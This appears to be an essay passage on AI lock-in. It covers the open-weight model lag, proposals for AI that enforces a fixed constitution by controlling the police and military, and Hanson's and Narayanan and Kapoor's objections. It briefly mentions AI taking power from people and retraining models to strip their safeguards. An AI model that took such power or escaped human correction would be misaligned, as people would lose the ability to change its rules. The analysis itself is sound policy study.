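*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) dates each open-weight model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model matched its score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap has gone up and down without an obvious trend. It was 71 days when Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 and 130 days when DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025. In hacking ability, AISI found recent open models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

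If the leading closed developers agree to withhold a dangerous ability that their models have just gained, and open-weight developers reach it independently, the agreement delays its spread by perhaps three months, or six for hacking. After that, anyone can download a model with that ability, and nobody can recall the copies. For the restraint to last longer, every company about to catch up would have to join, and after a release, so would everyone who might retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

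The agreement would gain more time if open-weight developers are copying the leaders, because they would then also slow down when the leaders held back. American companies and agencies accuse Chinese developers of distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Moonshot says Kimi K3's gains came from its own design, and 佘 points out that K3.1 Pro improved even after American companies had strengthened their defences against copying. That is some evidence of independence, although Moonshot could have collected answers before then.

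Raschka notes that companies may have had better models in private for some time, so the true gap could be longer. Only a small number of companies can still afford to train a frontier model, which makes a norm about training easier to monitor than a norm about use. But those companies are in at least two rival countries, and no backer has authority over both.

### AI that enforces a fixed constitution

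These conditions make most AI restraints look fragile. Yet advanced AI might let some early choices last longer than any norm in history, as Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human.

By their definition, an important feature of the long-term future is locked in at a particular time if there was notable uncertainty about it before then and much less afterwards, with far fewer outcomes still having a real chance. A feature can be locked in even if it could still be changed, as when a ruler could alter a law but almost certainly never will.

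Past arrangements ended because people forgot what the founders meant, successors wanted something else, or somebody overthrew them. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI could deal with all three. A computer can store an entire artificial mind that understands the founders' aims in detail, and keeping several copies protects it from errors. If each of three copies has an independent 1 per cent chance of getting a particular digit wrong, a majority vote is wrong about 0.03 per cent of the time. With five copies, the figure falls to about 0.001 per cent.

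Keeping an AI's goals stable is a harder problem, because they may change as it learns. Whenever a difficult case arose, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original system and tell it only what it needed to know. It could also brief several copies differently, then let them argue and vote. To prevent a revolt, an institution that already dominated the world could replace soldiers and police officers with loyal AI systems and watch everyone else closely enough to stop a rival from forming.

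In 2025 MacAskill summarized the mechanism in four steps. A dominant power trains an AGI to understand a constitution and aim to enforce it. It gives that AGI control over the military and the police, stores copies in many places, and periodically reloads the original to check that later versions have kept to its aims. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton, instead of the Supreme Court, what the American constitution means.

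A faithful copy of the founders' judgement would keep them from losing influence in the way most founders have. American regulators could put the phrase "the public interest" to new uses because the members of the 1922 conference were no longer there to object. Founders with such a copy would never entirely lose control, so their rule could last for centuries without facing the test that the 60-cycle supply passed.

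AI could also enforce norms of restraint, which usually lack an enforcer. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse suggest that "treaty bots" might verifiably enforce an agreement between two rivals. The agreement could last indefinitely, even if both sides came to regret it.

Finnveden and colleagues claim that this is feasible, not that it is likely. They are fairly confident about storing values and fending off attackers, but less sure that anyone can give an AI the intended goals and keep them stable. AI could also weaken rules. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) warns that perfect enforcement by AI agents could obstruct legal reform, but also that agents which reason and write at superhuman speed could make the law less stable. A company or government that controls such agents could also bring about conversion by choosing which laws to enforce.

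### MacAskill's estimate

*Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), the MacAskill essay that sets out these steps, also describes other ways early choices could persist. Rulers might stop ageing, or copy themselves as software. People might design AI systems, and eventually their own children, to share their values. A single power might face no competitors, or defence might become so much easier than attack that whoever first settled a star system could keep it.

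Death may matter less than this suggests. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg which indicates that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer without ageing. Most dictators evidently lose power for other reasons.

MacAskill also argues that a government could reach permanent control in stages, for example by using ten years in power to secure another 20, and those to secure 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". It works only if the chance of losing power in each period falls quickly. Suppose that chance is 20 per cent in the first period and halves in each period after that. The government then has about a 65 per cent chance of never losing power. If the chance of losing power stays at 20 per cent, the government has only about an 11 per cent chance of lasting even ten periods.

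Overall, MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes are spread, will fall by about a third this century. If the future were equally likely to be worth 0 or 100, the variance would be 2,500. A one-in-three chance that events this century will settle the outcome, and otherwise settle nothing, would reduce the expected variance by a third, to about 1,667. The estimate is therefore compatible with a future that probably stays open. MacAskill attributes most of the reduction to causes other than human extinction or AI taking power from people. He offers the figure as a personal judgement and doesn't derive it.

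### Hanson's objections

Hanson's Overcoming Bias review of MacAskill's 2022 book predates the essay, but most of its objections still apply. Hanson argues that immortality doesn't enable anyone to take over the world, since we can easily imagine immortals who go on competing. Of MacAskill's scenarios, he thinks only an extremely fast jump, in which one AI outgrows everyone else combined, comes close to producing permanent control, and he considers such a jump unlikely.

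MacAskill's later essay partly answers this. It allows for a group of allied countries, or for several powers that each lock in their own territory. But he still expects an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, to turn a small lead into a decisive one, so the disagreement about speed remains.

Hanson also observes that software "consistently rots". Backup copies don't solve this, because a program usually stops working when the systems around it change. A copy of Madison's mind would have the same difficulty with drones or genetic engineering, because somebody would have to explain them and the explanation could influence its verdict. Briefing several copies differently would reveal the problem if they disagreed, but it wouldn't show which copy Madison would have sided with. Finnveden and colleagues accept that an institution might have to avoid such questions, in the extreme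 case by halting progress in philosophy or technology. Permanent rules therefore seem possible mainly for a power that is willing to stagnate and has no competitor to take advantage of it.

MacAskill's book favoured institutions strong enough to limit competition while humanity reflects on its values. Hanson's greatest worry is that such central powers would lock in values faster than competition would. MacAskill's 2025 essay lists the global concentration of power among the main causes of lock-in, so their views on this danger have moved closer.

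### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that the world will change fast enough for any of this. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025, they compare AI with electricity and the internet. They distinguish between inventing new methods, developing products, and reorganising work around those products, which takes decades. Factories did not see large productivity gains until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station opened, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers.

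"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that progress will be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. A tool for detecting sepsis did well in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Failures like this make hospitals and regulators move carefully, which keeps people in control and gives them time to correct bad rules. If AI develops this way, the older technologies are a good guide, and early norms will matter about as much as they did for electricity.

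Their emphasis has shifted since then. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but think organisations will limit the pace of social change. They also expect very capable models to remain widely available, so they put more weight on resilience than on keeping dangerous abilities scarce. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents produced.

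Slow adoption is a strong argument about the economy as a whole but a weaker one against lock-in. Hospitals and schools could take 30 years to adapt to AI, while one government could put it in charge of its police in five. Narayanan himself makes an exception for sudden breaks with the past, saying in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that the framework holds "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, changes the pattern.

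### What would favour each side

The automation of AI research is the most informative trend to watch. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of its research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. Narayanan replied that the share at the highest level of automation was still zero. He predicts that even if individual tasks were fully automated, people would still do the work between them, which is hard to specify, and that this bottleneck keeps people in control. He thinks they could lose that control in a closed loop that runs without them, and that regulating such loops would be better than limiting computing power.

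If AI takes over nearly all of these tasks by 2028 but progress speeds up only modestly, Narayanan and Kapoor will have been right about the most important point. If progress at the leading company reaches several times its historical rate, the forecasts of a short window will look much more plausible, as will MacAskill's expectation that a small lead can become decisive.

As a second check, investigators could measure the gap between closed and open-weight models. An intelligence explosion at one company should widen the gap from three months to a year or more. If the gap stays near three months while AI does most of the research, that supports Hanson's expectation of continued competition. But companies may keep their best models private, so investigators would need to compare internal models too.

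Researchers could test whether a model's values are stable by storing it now and bringing it back in 2030. They could brief separate copies differently, then ask each to judge cases that nobody had foreseen. If the copies reached the same verdicts, one of the main doubts about a permanent constitution would weaken. If the verdicts depended heavily on the briefing, Hanson's comparison with software would look apt.

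Governments' choices matter more than any of these measurements. Lock-in would become a practical concern if a major power gave AI systems authority over its police or armed forces under instructions that later leaders could not change, or if two rivals accepted AI enforcement of a treaty. If armies and courts in 2030 still require a person to approve serious decisions, and elected officials can still rewrite the rules, control will have stayed with people, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect.
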